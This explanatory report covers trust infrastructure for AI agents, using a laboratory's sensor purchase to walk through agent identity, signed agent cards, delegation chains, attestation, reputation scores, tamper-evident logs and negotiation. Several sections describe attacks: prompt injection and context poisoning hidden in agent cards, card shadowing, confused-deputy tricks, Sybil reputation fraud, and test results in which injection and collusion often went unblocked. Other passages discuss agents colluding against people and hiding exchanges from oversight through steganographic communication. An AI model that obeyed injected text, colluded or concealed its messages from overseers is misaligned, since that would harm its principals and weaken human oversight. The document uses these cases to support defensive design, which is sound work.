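# Trust infrastructure for AI agents: shared tools, test arenas and the fragmentation of standards

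## What trust infrastructure for AI agents is meant to do

Trust infrastructure for AI agents is the shared technology and institutions that let agents acting for different people and companies rely on one another's claims and commitments. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, calling other software or making payments, towards a goal someone has given it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When one company runs both agents in an exchange, it can settle most questions of trust internally, but trust is harder to establish when the agents have different principals who have never dealt with each other.

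A small laboratory might use an AI agent to buy £400 worth of temperature sensors. The agent finds a good price from a supplier that nobody at the laboratory has heard of, and that supplier also uses an agent to handle its sales. Before paying, the purchasing agent needs answers to five questions. The table pairs each question with the piece of infrastructure that would provide the answer. Most of the names for these pieces come from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues them and the open problems with each.

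| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | An agent ID: a unique identifier for this running copy of the agent, hard to forge |
| For whom does it act? | Identity binding: a link from the agent to a person or company that the law can reach |
| What may it promise? | A credential, signed by its principal, that states the limits of its authority |
| Has it kept promises before? | A registry or review system with a record of past dealings |
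| What happens if it fails? | A commitment device such as escrow, a channel for reporting incidents, and a rollback that reverses the payment |

The supplier's agent needs the same questions answered about the laboratory, which could take the sensors and not pay. Each question needs its own answer, because a supplier may be who it claims to be and still have no stock. The row on past dealings is the least settled, since Chan and colleagues raise a registry or review system only as a research question.

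### Protocols, standards and signatures

A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages between systems. It might require that a price request specify a product and a quantity. A standard is a published specification that many parties agree to follow, and a protocol becomes one when enough of them adopt it. Standards allow interoperability, the ability of independently built systems to work together without custom integration. Fifty laboratories and fifty suppliers would need up to 2,500 custom connections to link every laboratory with every supplier, but only 100 implementations of a shared standard, one for each organization.

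Two protocols come up throughout the subject. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data, such as the laboratory's stock database. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, connects agents to each other. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes it as covering how one agent discovers another, negotiates permissions, exchanges structured messages and manages long-running tasks.

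Much of what the table lists depends on digital signatures. The supplier's agent has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign an offer ("20 sensors, £400, delivery by Friday"), its software computes a short fingerprint of the text and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The laboratory's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if a single character of the offer has changed or if someone without the private key produced the signature.

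A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a certain text. It does not show who the holder is, so identity binding is a separate job, and it does not show that the text is true. A signed message that twenty sensors have left the warehouse is good evidence of who sent it, but not of what is in the box. *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, starts from this problem. It argues that encryption and signatures helped to make a £24 trillion digital economy possible but do not extend to the physical world.

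### The cost of dealing with strangers

Finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement all take time or money. Economists call these transaction costs and associate the idea with Ronald Coase. If a technician whose time costs £30 an hour spends three hours comparing suppliers, checking that the cheapest one exists and chasing the delivery, that adds £90, or more than a fifth of the value of the sensors. On a £40,000 order, the same £90 would be about 0.2% of the value. These costs matter most for small deals with new partners, so the laboratory sensibly returns to its usual supplier, or buys through a marketplace that has done some of the checking and charges a fee for it.

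*Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis for ARIA's programme of the same name on secure coordination between agents, makes an economic case for this infrastructure. If agents could search, bargain and verify cheaply enough, deals that are now too small to be worth discussing would become possible. For example, a delivery van might cause two pence worth of pollution on a residential street. That is too little to justify a contract, so the council either closes the street to vehicles or leaves the residents to breathe the fumes. The van's agent could instead pay the residents' agents a small fee for each trip. ARIA also argues that shared security protocols would make agents more independent, because they could find each other and deal directly rather than through a platform whose owner controls identity, rules and fees.

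The thesis supports these claims with examples, not measurements, and there is reason to expect the savings to be uneven, because agents also make fraud easier. A swindler can run a hundred fake suppliers as easily as one. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to undermine a network. Searching and haggling may well get cheaper without any new infrastructure while checking gets harder, and the laboratory saves its £90 only if checking becomes cheap as well.

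The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes uncertainty over the reliability, security and trustworthiness of agents as a barrier to their adoption (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It lists infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents among the research priorities.

### Why human cues of trust do not carry over

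A human buyer judges an unknown seller partly by a familiar brand, tidy premises or a competent voice on the telephone. These cues are imperfect, but they work because they are hard to fake. A high-street shop, for example, takes money and years to build. Online, such cues are much less reliable, because anyone can copy a logo and a language model can write confident product pages for honest and fraudulent firms alike.

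An agent also faces the risk that the page containing the cues contains an attack. Chan and colleagues point out that changes to a web page too slight for a person to notice can hide a prompt injection, which is content that hijacks an agent by posing as an instruction. The supplier's own website is therefore a bad basis for the purchasing agent's opinion of the supplier. A better basis is a machine-readable statement about a specific fact, signed by someone other than the supplier and written in a fixed format that a program can parse and check.

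A signed credential can still be worthless if its issuer doesn't check the claims it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites. It claimed to verify their policies but often carried out no checks. In 2009 the researcher Benjamin Edelman presented evidence that websites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it, apparently because dubious sites had the most to gain from a badge. Digitally signing the certificates would not have helped, since every signature would have been valid. Signed credentials replace trust in the supplier with trust in the issuer, so somebody has to monitor the issuers.

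### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan and colleagues use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with its surroundings. They exclude whatever an agent needs merely to run, such as memory and cloud computing. Most work on making agents safe instead changes the agent itself, through training, prompting or filtering training data. Chan and colleagues compare that work to driver training, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that affect everyone who uses the road.

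The laboratory buying the sensor cannot retrain the supplier's agent or inspect how its developer trained it, but it can use external measures, such as insisting that the agent be bound to a registered company and holding the £400 in escrow until delivery. Chan and colleagues sort such measures by function. Attribution ties actions and properties to particular agents and their users, interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with their counterparties, and response infrastructure detects and repairs harm. External measures can also reinforce internal ones. If agents refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate for certain safeguards, much as browsers warn against websites without a secure connection, developers have a commercial reason to build those safeguards in.

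Proponents of trust infrastructure acknowledge its limits. Binding an agent to a company does not settle who pays when the agent errs, which remains a matter for law. Identity checks reduce privacy, and attackers can use the IDs that help victims trace agents to pick targets. Some properties may be impossible to certify, including a useful bound on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, which is what a cautious buyer would most like to see.

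### Scaling Trust and the case for separating coordination from alignment

ARIA is funding a large attempt to build such infrastructure, *Scaling Trust*, which has a budget of nearly £50m and three tracks, according to its programme page. The first is an arena, an adversarial test environment with a multi-million-pound prize pool, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027, according to the programme's arena page. The second pays for open-source tools that agents can use in the arena and elsewhere. The third is fundamental research, in the hope of replacing some trial and error with proofs. In its answers to applicants (2026), ARIA places the technology at levels 3 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly from proof of concept to tests in a realistic setting. It wants to reach level 7, a working prototype in real operating conditions.

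According to the programme's thesis, agents that represent people well need alignment (they pursue what their principals want), intelligence (they are capable enough for the task) and coordination (they can deal with others whose aims and information differ from their own). ARIA reasons that industry is already working on alignment and intelligence, so the programme focuses on coordination. ARIA believes coordination can be worked on separately, and expects to make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

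Part of this is clearly right. The laboratory's bank can cap the purchasing agent's payments without anyone having to solve alignment first. If the bank refuses any payment above £400, the limit holds whether the agent is clumsy, hijacked or pursuing some aim of its own.

Other tools, though, can enable a misaligned agent to do more harm by helping it find partners easily, make credible commitments and talk in private. The tools that let a buyer's agent and a seller's agent close a confidential sale would work equally well for two sellers' agents fixing a price. Chan and colleagues point out more generally that better cooperation among agents can harm those outside the coalition, including people less able to use the technology.

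ARIA concedes much of this. Its listed concerns include that teaching agents cryptography could let unaligned agents or malicious actors "collude and cartelise against humans", and that early versions of the tools could leak information. It plans an oversight board for changes to the arena's challenges and a registry of incidents. Yet its thesis also lists steganographic communication, which hides the true nature of an exchange from oversight, among the special abilities of agents that could create new value. The agency has also told applicants that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals that emphasise safety too much will be at a disadvantage, although it welcomes tools for monitoring what agents do. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, names the ARIA thesis as one inspiration for its own funding call on the risks from large ecosystems of interacting agents.

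So the claim is a good guide to dividing research labour, and "headway" strictly requires no more than that. Whether the results are safe to give to a misaligned agent depends on the tool. Chan and colleagues judge rollbacks and oversight layers (systems that let a person or a trusted program stop an agent's action) most useful against misuse and misalignment. They judge commitment devices and communication protocols most important for avoiding failures of cooperation, and identity binding useful for both purposes. ARIA expects its tools track to concentrate on negotiation and on a "security reasoner", which turns a principal's security requirements into a working protocol, often a cryptographic one. The security reasoner can protect the laboratory's data, but ARIA's worry about teaching agents cryptography also applies most directly to it.

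### Too few shared standards, and too many

All of this assumes that the two agents can read each other's messages, IDs and credentials. Some infrastructure is useful whether or not others adopt it. For example, the laboratory benefits from a way to reverse its own agent's mistakes even if no supplier has one. But an agent ID is useful only if the other side recognises it, and a communication protocol is useful only if both sides use it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026) that without interoperability, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

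There are many protocols and standards efforts for AI agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) lists MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol, Microsoft's NLWeb (which gives websites a natural-language interface) and a community group at the web standards body W3C. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) includes others, such as agents.json and the Eclipse Foundation's LMOS. These do not necessarily compete. MCP was designed to connect agents to tools, and A2A to connect agents to each other, while every NLWeb endpoint is also an MCP server. But the distinction between tools and agents is not sharp. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* notes that a tool can be regarded as an agent with little autonomy, and an agent as a tool with a lot of it.

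Not every company benefits from common standards. A dominant firm may gain from an ID or reputation system that does not recognise its competitors' agents, as Chan and colleagues note, and smaller developers may lose out even with a better design. Settling quickly on one standard is also risky, because a widely used but insecure protocol is hard to leave. The first to switch lose traffic and benefit only once enough others have followed. While standards remain fragmented, the laboratory may be unable to buy the best sensors on offer because the seller's agent has an ID in a format its own agent cannot read, or it may end up supporting four or five formats for the sake of £400 orders.

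## How an agent proves its identity, its authority and its record

Even if the laboratory's agent and the supplier's agent share a message format, the laboratory's agent still has to find the supplier's agent and check its identity, authority and past conduct before paying. Separate tools handle these jobs, and most of the tools are older than AI agents.

### The agent card

An agent card is a machine-readable file that lists what an agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Under the A2A protocol, the card sits at a fixed path on the operator's website, so the laboratory's agent needs only the supplier's domain to fetch it. The table shows what the supplier might publish, based on the fields in specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

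| Field | What the supplier might enter |
|---|---|
| Name, description, version | "Sensor sales agent"; sells temperature sensors; version 2.1 |
| Supported interfaces | The address for messages, the message format and the protocol version |
| Capabilities | Optional features, such as live progress updates |
| Default input and output modes | Text and structured data |
| Skills | "Quote a price" and "Take an order", each with an ID, a description and tags |
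| Security schemes (optional) | How callers must authenticate |
| Signatures (optional) | One or more digital signatures over the card |

The card contains no passwords. The calling agent gets its credentials through a separate process that A2A does not define, and the supplier's server checks them on every request (Red Hat, 2025). If the laboratory and the supplier have not dealt with each other before, the laboratory may have to open an account before its agent can order anything. A2A also has no standard registry (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so the agent must get the supplier's domain from somewhere else, such as a catalogue. The card describes skills only by name, tags and examples, so the agent has to judge whether "thermal probes" are what it wants.

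To sign a card, the supplier's software first puts the fields into a fixed order and removes optional spacing, so that copies with the same content become identical strings of characters. It then signs the string with its private key and attaches the signature, a label for the key and often the address of the matching public key. The laboratory's agent repeats the first step on the copy it received, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

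Without this check, anyone who can alter or replace the card can redirect the laboratory's orders to another server or remove a requirement to authenticate, according to *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent framework AG2. Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has identified. In shadowing, a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where messages are sent. In context poisoning, an attacker uses the descriptions in a card for prompt injection.

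A signature stops shadowing only if the laboratory's agent knows whose key to expect. Otherwise, a fraudster can copy the supplier's card, change the address and sign the result with his own key, and the signature will be valid. The laboratory therefore needs what *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* calls a trust policy, which specifies which issuers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card. Even a signature from an accepted issuer does not protect against poisoned text that the card's real owner put there. A2A supports signing but does not enforce it, so many cards may be unsigned. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* links this lack of enforcement to spoofing.

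A card signed with a known key can still contain false claims. If it advertises sensors accurate to 0.1°C, the signature only lets the laboratory prove later that the supplier made that claim.

### Whose key is it?

An agent can prove that it holds a private key by signing a random number that the other side has just chosen. An earlier signature can't be reused, because the number is different each time. Tying the key to somebody is harder, and four schemes do this in different ways.

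| Scheme | What the key is tied to | Who issues | Who verifies | How revocation works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-bound key | A web domain | The domain's owner publishes the key, and a certificate authority vouches for control of the domain | Any client that can reach the domain | The owner removes the key, though clients with a stored copy may accept it for a while |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | One running piece of software | A server belonging to the organisation that runs the software | Services in that organisation, or in partners that accept its issuer | Mainly by expiry: identities are short-lived and the issuer stops renewing them |
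| Decentralized identifier with verifiable credentials | The holder of a key, plus facts that others have signed about the holder | The holder creates the identifier, and outside issuers sign the credentials | Anyone who can look up the identifier and accepts the issuers | The holder replaces the key, or an issuer marks a credential as withdrawn |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator of automated web traffic | The operator publishes its keys in a directory on its own site | The website that receives the request | The operator can take a key out of its directory |

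For a small purchase, a domain-bound key is the obvious place to start, because the supplier already has a website. But it shows only control of a domain, which a fraudster can register for a few pounds a year, and web certificates have also had failures. SPIFFE works well inside a company, where one team can register all the software. Decentralized identifiers come closest to what the laboratory wants, since a company registry could sign a credential stating that the key belongs to a particular firm. This works only if registries issue such credentials and the laboratory's agent accepts them.

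Web Bot Auth is a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes the group's task as authenticating automated clients that visit websites. Under its draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an automated client signs its web requests and adds a header, Signature-Agent, that helps the website find the right public key. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft is meant to become a standard but was still at its first working-group version in September 2026. The signature would help the supplier's website recognise the laboratory's agent when it reads the price list, but would not show whether the agent may buy.

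None of the four schemes was designed around an AI agent's particular mix of model, instructions and owner. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a set of trust protocols, criticises existing schemes for tying a key to just one thing, such as a running program or a key holder. No single scheme would tell the laboratory who wrote the supplier's agent, what code it runs and who operates it. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF with no standing as a standard, makes a similar complaint about OAuth, the common system for letting an application act for a user. Sharif argues that OAuth authenticates the container and not the part inside that makes decisions, so two copies of an agent running side by side may look identical to the services they use.

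Many services have not chosen any scheme. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. He works for a security company and argues for adding these protections, so an independent count would be useful.

### Passing on authority

Suppose a laboratory signs a grant that lets its agent spend up to £500, on sensors only, within 24 hours. The agent chooses a supplier and has a sub-agent make the purchase under a grant with tighter limits. The supplier needs to know whether the order binds the laboratory.

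| | Signed by | Names the key of | Limit | Purpose | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | The laboratory | The agent | £500 | Sensors, any supplier | 24 hours |
| Second grant | The agent | The sub-agent | £400 | Sensors, this supplier | 1 hour |
| Order | The sub-agent | – | £400 | 20 sensors, this supplier | – |

When the order arrives, the supplier's agent first checks the laboratory's signature on the first grant, using a key that it can tie to the laboratory. It then checks that the key named in the first grant signed the second, and that the key named in the second signed the order. Next it compares the limits line by line. Finally, it checks that neither grant has expired or been revoked, and that it has not already filled the same order.

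A grant can never permit more than the grant it derives from. If S is the set of actions each party may authorise or take, then S(sub-agent) ⊆ S(agent) ⊆ S(laboratory). If the agent writes £600 into the second grant, by mistake or because someone has hijacked it, the supplier refuses because the agent's own limit is £500, even though its signature is valid. If one link could widen the authority, whoever controlled that link could restore everything the laboratory had withheld. Time limits follow the same rule, so a one-hour grant issued 30 minutes before the first one expires must end after 30 minutes.

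However, narrowing each grant doesn't cap total spending. The agent could authorise two sub-agents to spend £400 each. Both grants fit within the £500 limit, but together the sub-agents could spend £800 with two suppliers that can't see each other's orders. Someone has to keep a running total, and the simplest candidate is the bank, which can refuse any payment that would take the total past £500.

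InterSAGE has the fullest set of rules for delegation chains. Each grant must be a subset of the one above it, and revoking a grant cancels every grant below it. Zou and colleagues also limit the number of links and keep each sub-agent in the same customer account as its parent. The account rule blocks one way of making improper authority look legitimate, but it also prevents the laboratory's agent from using this mechanism to hire another company's purchasing agent.

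Sometimes the job turns out to need more authority than the agent has, for instance because delivery brings the price to £420. A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation, and the request can be passed up the chain until it reaches someone who can approve it. Ghumare says that credentials should arrive over a separate channel, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read them, and that the pause must never count as permission.

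### Stolen keys, late revocation and tricked agents

If someone steals the sub-agent's key, the thief can place orders that look genuine. The narrow grant limits the damage to £400 with one supplier for an hour. A thief with the laboratory's own key could write new grants of any size, so Zou and colleagues want a separate trusted component to hold the private key and sign on the agent's behalf, without the agent's program ever having access to it. Depending on the stakes, that component could keep the key in a protected file, the operating system's key store or a secure area of the processor.

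Revoking a key helps only once the other party learns of it. Suppose the laboratory discovers the theft and revokes the key at 10:00. If the supplier updates its list of revoked keys every 30 minutes and last did so at 9:55, it will still accept a forged order at 10:20. More frequent checks shorten this window but need a revocation service that is always available. Short-lived grants are a simpler defence, provided the expiry date is protected. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a design that combines several of the checks in this section, found that their own test system stored the expiry date next to the signed data instead of inside it, so an attacker able to edit a certificate might have extended its life.

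Signatures offer no protection when an attacker tricks an agent into misusing its authority. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy. For example, text hidden in the supplier's card might trick the sub-agent into paying £400 for two sensors instead of 20. The order would be signed with the right key, stay within the limit and go to the approved supplier, so every check on the chain would pass.

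Nguyen and Husain tested a version of this attack by hiding an instruction in notes that an agent had to read. The attack failed in 51% of trials with no defences and in 52% with all their blocking checks in place. The outcome depended on the model. Two models never resisted the attack, and another resisted it 93% of the time. Zou and colleagues leave this kind of attack out of InterSAGE because they consider it a failure of the model's reasoning, not of the protocol. That is reasonable, but a purchasing agent constantly reads text from strangers, so its principal should set the limits on the assumption that someone will eventually trick it. A more specific grant would also help. If the laboratory had authorised "at least 20 sensors for at most £400", the supplier's agent or the bank could have rejected the bad deal automatically.

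### What the agent is running

Attestation is signed evidence about what software or hardware is running. It matters because an agent can keep the same name and key while its operator, or an intruder, replaces the model behind it.

In ATI, an organisation records each agent's approved model, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task). Before the agent acts, a checking program compares its current set-up with the record. For the prompt, it compares hashes, short fingerprints of the kind used in digital signatures. In tests, the check raised the share of trials in which a silent change of model was stopped from 0% to 100%, and the share for an edited system prompt from 27% to 100%. The change of model is the more telling case because the replacement did its job, and neither its replies nor the other agents revealed the change.

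These figures come from a simulation in which the checking program ran in the same process as the agents, so no untrusted party could lie about the measurements. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that lets a receiving organisation check signed reports from the caller's computer. They did not attack that package in their experiments, and they acknowledge that a compromised computer could send false reports.

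Special hardware can make such lies harder. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and can produce a certificate of what it ran. Verifiable computing gets a similar result mathematically, by attaching a proof to the output that takes much less computation to check than repeating the calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as one of integrity, meaning that the stated program produced this output from this input. Some systems can also show that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that the website's information was correct.

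Perfect attestation would show the laboratory that the supplier's agent is running the model and prompt the supplier approved. But that prompt could instruct the agent to overcharge new customers, and the hash would still match without revealing the prompt's contents. An outside auditor could read the prompt and sign a statement about it, which would be more useful, although the auditor still couldn't promise how the model will respond to every message. Attestation is best at detecting unapproved changes, so it is most useful when someone has examined the approved version.

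### What the agent has done before

With no proof of how the supplier's agent will behave, the laboratory might look at its past. A simple reputation score is

score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

where s is the number of good ratings and f the number of bad ones. The formula adds one imaginary rating of each kind. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5, and a single good rating raises the score to 0.67 and not to a perfect 1. It is also the right estimate of a seller's chance of doing well next time, if every possible chance seemed equally likely at the outset and the ratings are honest and independent.

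An honest seller with 45 good ratings and 5 bad ones scores 46/52, or 0.88. A fraudster who creates 60 fake customers, who each leave a good rating, scores 61/62, or 0.98. If the fraudster then takes one £400 payment and sends nothing, the scheme is profitable if each fake identity costs less than about £6.67.

That threshold makes the scoring system look safer than it is, because the fraudster doesn't need 60 fakes. Seven would give a score of 8/9, or 0.889, just ahead of the honest seller's 0.885. A single £400 theft would then pay even if each identity cost £57. A fraudster who pays for 60 can also steal more than once. After six victims have left bad ratings, the score is still 61/68, or 0.90, so a seventh buyer who looks only at scores would still choose the fraudster. Seven thefts bring in £2,800, or almost £47 for each fake identity.

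So the cost of an identity matters more than the formula. In ATI an agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, and anyone can generate new keys for almost nothing. The certificate that links the key to an organisation can make fakes expensive if the issuer checks that the organisation is real. A marketplace can also accept ratings only from customers who paid. The fraudster can pay himself, but if the marketplace keeps 3% of each sale, 60 fake purchases at £400 would cost him £720 in fees. Ratings would have to count in proportion to the money spent, because otherwise he could make 60 purchases of a penny each.

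ERC-8004, a specification for the Ethereum blockchain, puts this kind of information in public registries. One lists agents, another collects feedback about them and a third records checks by outside validators. Everyone can see the same entries without relying on a single marketplace to keep them, but the entries can still be false. Allen and colleagues count the ability to create accounts without registration or identification among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies. This helps software that cannot open a bank account, but it also makes it easy for one person to pose as many customers and leave fake feedback.

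Totals of registered agents or posted ratings are weak evidence of real use, because one person can register many agents and post many ratings. A better measure would be the share of ratings that follow a payment between parties with no common owner. Allen and colleagues ask for similar evidence about agent payments. They judge that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments in general, and want its supporters to measure its benefits over centralised alternatives instead of showing only that it can work.

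### Records that show tampering

If the sensors never arrive, the laboratory will want a reliable account of what the two agents did. A common way to keep one is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 records the supplier's offer, entry 2 the order and entry 3 the payment. If the supplier later changes the offer in entry 1, the hash stored in entry 2 no longer matches it. To hide the change, the supplier would have to rewrite every later entry and sign each one again.

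Nguyen and Husain tested ATI's log by tampering with it. Their verification step caught forged signatures and changes to the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and the tool's input. It missed deletions from the end of the log, because nothing in the log recorded how long it should be. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also create a complete false history that passed every check.

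The laboratory should not depend on a log that the supplier alone controls. If the two agents exchange signed copies of the latest hash after each step, neither can later shorten or replace its log without contradicting what the other holds. Zou and colleagues suggest sending the latest hash to a public timestamping service from time to time, which has the same effect. Neither method helps with events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start.

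An accurate log can reveal patterns that no single permission check would catch. In one ATI test, a request combined private data from two offices to build a profile of a person. Nguyen and Husain could not block it without also blocking legitimate work that looks identical, so they had the log flag such requests for human review.

### Two designs that combine the parts

ATI and InterSAGE overlap substantially, but they differ in whom the parties must trust and in how much evidence supports them.

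| | ATI | InterSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of trust | Each organisation issues its own certificates, and partners exchange keys beforehand | A Global Agent Registry, central or federated, signs each agent's identity card |
| Identity covers | Organisation and role | Developer, code, operator and place of deployment |
| Delegation | A ban on changing another organisation's records; no signed grants | A signed chain of shrinking permissions |
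| Record | Signed hash chain | Signed hash chain, including results and usage costs |
| Evidence | Simulated attacks and released code | Arguments about the design; tests and formal verification left for later |

ATI is awkward to use between the laboratory and the supplier because they have never met. Partners in ATI must exchange certificate-authority keys before their first request, and they need some other way to confirm that each key belongs to a real company. InterSAGE uses its registry for this, so any two agents can start from a common source of trust. However, Zou and colleagues say that a compromise of the registry would be catastrophic.

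ATI's main result is that switching on all the blocking checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Nguyen and Husain simulated eight universities, ran the attacks in two of them, and used 14 kinds of attack with five agent models. Without the three kinds that they had not measured at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

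The 84% is an average over a list of attacks that the researchers chose themselves. Ten of the 14 attacks have a check designed to stop them, and their final figures run from 71% to 100%. Compromised agents, prompt injection and collusion have no blocking check. They end at 67%, 52% and 32% respectively, and the researchers treat the changes in these three figures as noise. Including more attacks of this kind would have lowered the average without any change to ATI. The agent models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may do better or worse where only their own judgement can stop an attack, but the checks written in ordinary code should not depend on the model.

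The simulation also simplified the checks between universities, the step that matters most to parties that don't know each other. All eight universities ran in one process, and the system checked a caller's key and certificate once, on entry. When one university passed a request to another, the only entry check was whether the partner had been revoked, although the rules on reading and writing data still applied.

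InterSAGE has no comparable results, because Zou and colleagues present it as a positioning paper and leave the implementation, speed measurements and attack tests to later work. The paper describes the identity card as four independently checked facts, but in its formula for the card, only the registry signs, and its signature covers an identifier, a public key and a maximum set of permissions. Under that formula, the laboratory has to trust that the registry properly checked the developer, code and operator.

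The published steps for two agents to authenticate each other also look weaker than the usual method. Each side signs a random number it chose itself, not one the other side has just sent, so an impostor might record the supplier's reply to one customer and replay it to another. The two sides then compute a shared secret from values they have already sent over the network, so anyone who could read those messages could compute it too. An encrypted connection underneath would hide the values from outsiders, and a full specification could repair both problems. Formal verification is meant to find flaws of this sort.

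InterSAGE limits a session to the permissions that both agents hold, as narrowed by the responding agent's policy. That makes sense for two agents working on the same files, but it could block a sale. If the buyer's agent is permitted only to pay and the seller's agent only to ship, they have no permissions in common.

### The privacy cost of being recognisable

A persistent identifier that helps the laboratory judge a supplier also lets suppliers track the laboratory. If the same key signs every order, suppliers who compare notes can reconstruct much of what the laboratory is working on. Nguyen and Husain accept that ATI's certificates and logs may expose patterns of communication and relationships between organisations. Their log stores hashes of the tools' inputs instead of the text, but a hash gives weak protection to values that are easy to guess. Someone who wants to know the price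 in an entry could hash every whole number of pounds up to 1,000 and look for a match, unless the software added a secret random value before hashing.

The delegation chain also reveals the buyer's spending limit. To check that £400 is within the laboratory's limit, the supplier has to see the £500 in the first grant, and a seller who knows that the buyer can pay £500 has little reason to offer £400. The agents can agree a price before the laboratory's agent shows its grants, but the supplier will still know the limit the next time they negotiate.

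*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed selective disclosure for agents that use A2A, though a later draft has replaced it. The issuer hashes each fact together with a random value and signs the set of hashes. The holder reveals only the facts that a deal requires, along with their random values, and the other side checks them against the signed hashes. The laboratory could show that it is a registered organisation without naming the person who approved the purchase. To keep the £500 limit hidden, the issuer would need to include a statement such as "limit of at least £400". A zero-knowledge proof could instead establish that £400 is within the limit without revealing the limit. Zou and colleagues mention such proofs as a future extension, but their current design shows the other agent every attribute on the card.

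Google Cloud and Ghumare describe a simpler measure in A2A, where the server gives an extended agent card only to authenticated callers. A supplier could use this to keep its trade prices or internal services off the public card.

Selective disclosure hides facts, but two suppliers may still notice that they received the same signed credential. The laboratory could avoid this by using a fresh credential for each purchase, but it would then start every time as a newcomer with a score of 0.5. Losing its history matters less for a buyer than for a seller. A supplier who is paid before shipping has little need of the customer's history, while the laboratory, which has to pay first, has good reason to ask for the supplier's. A sensible default would give sellers long-lived public identities and let buyers use short-lived ones linked to a real organisation. Only an agreed third party could uncover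 that link, and only after a dispute.

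## How agents reach agreements and check that they were kept

The laboratory's agent has now established who the supplier is and what the supplier's agent is allowed to promise. The two agents still have to agree on terms and make sure both sides keep them. ARIA calls any such arrangement a contract, whether it is a legal agreement or a security protocol, and splits the work among four software components.

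| Component | Input | Output | In the sensor purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering | A user's vague wishes | A security policy | "Decent sensors, not too dear, keep the project quiet" becomes: 20 sensors accurate to 0.1°C, at most £500, never reveal the limit or the project |
| Negotiation | Each side's policy | A shared policy | 20 sensors for £400 by Friday; the supplier gets the money once they pass a test |
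| Security reasoner | The shared policy | A protocol and the software that runs it | An escrow program with a deadline and a rule for disputes |
| Report | A trace of what happened | A short, convincing statement | "Paid £400 on Friday; all 20 sensors passed", with the signed records attached |

ARIA treats this split as a convenient abstraction, and real tools may merge the stages. Errors in one component can affect all the later ones, because each component treats the previous one's output as correct.

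A technician who asks an AI agent for sensors "good to 0.1°C" wants readings within 0.1°C of the true temperature. The agent might instead record a resolution of 0.1°C, which only means that the display changes in steps of that size. A sensor can then be wrong by a full degree and still pass every later check. The agent could prevent this by asking the technician which meaning was intended, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offers funding for interactive tools that find and resolve such ambiguities.

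Agents can fail to reach agreement even when an acceptable deal exists. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tested groups of agents that voted on deals, with an adversary among them. The honest agents judged accurately whom to trust, yet between 47.0% and 64.5% of the negotiations ended without agreement, depending on the model and setting, even though each had a possible deal that met all the honest agents' minimum terms and could pass without the adversary's vote. Guidance on how to use those judgements raised one model's agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points in one setting, so that model had not been making full use of them.

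An agent can also reach a deal that serves its principal badly. If the supplier's agent talks the laboratory's agent into revealing its £500 limit, the price may settle at £495. A benchmark that counted only agreements would score this as a success, but *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks agents against duties borrowed from the law of agency. The laboratory's agent meets the duty of loyalty, because the price is no worse than the laboratory's limit, and it stays within its authority, but it breaches confidentiality by revealing the limit.

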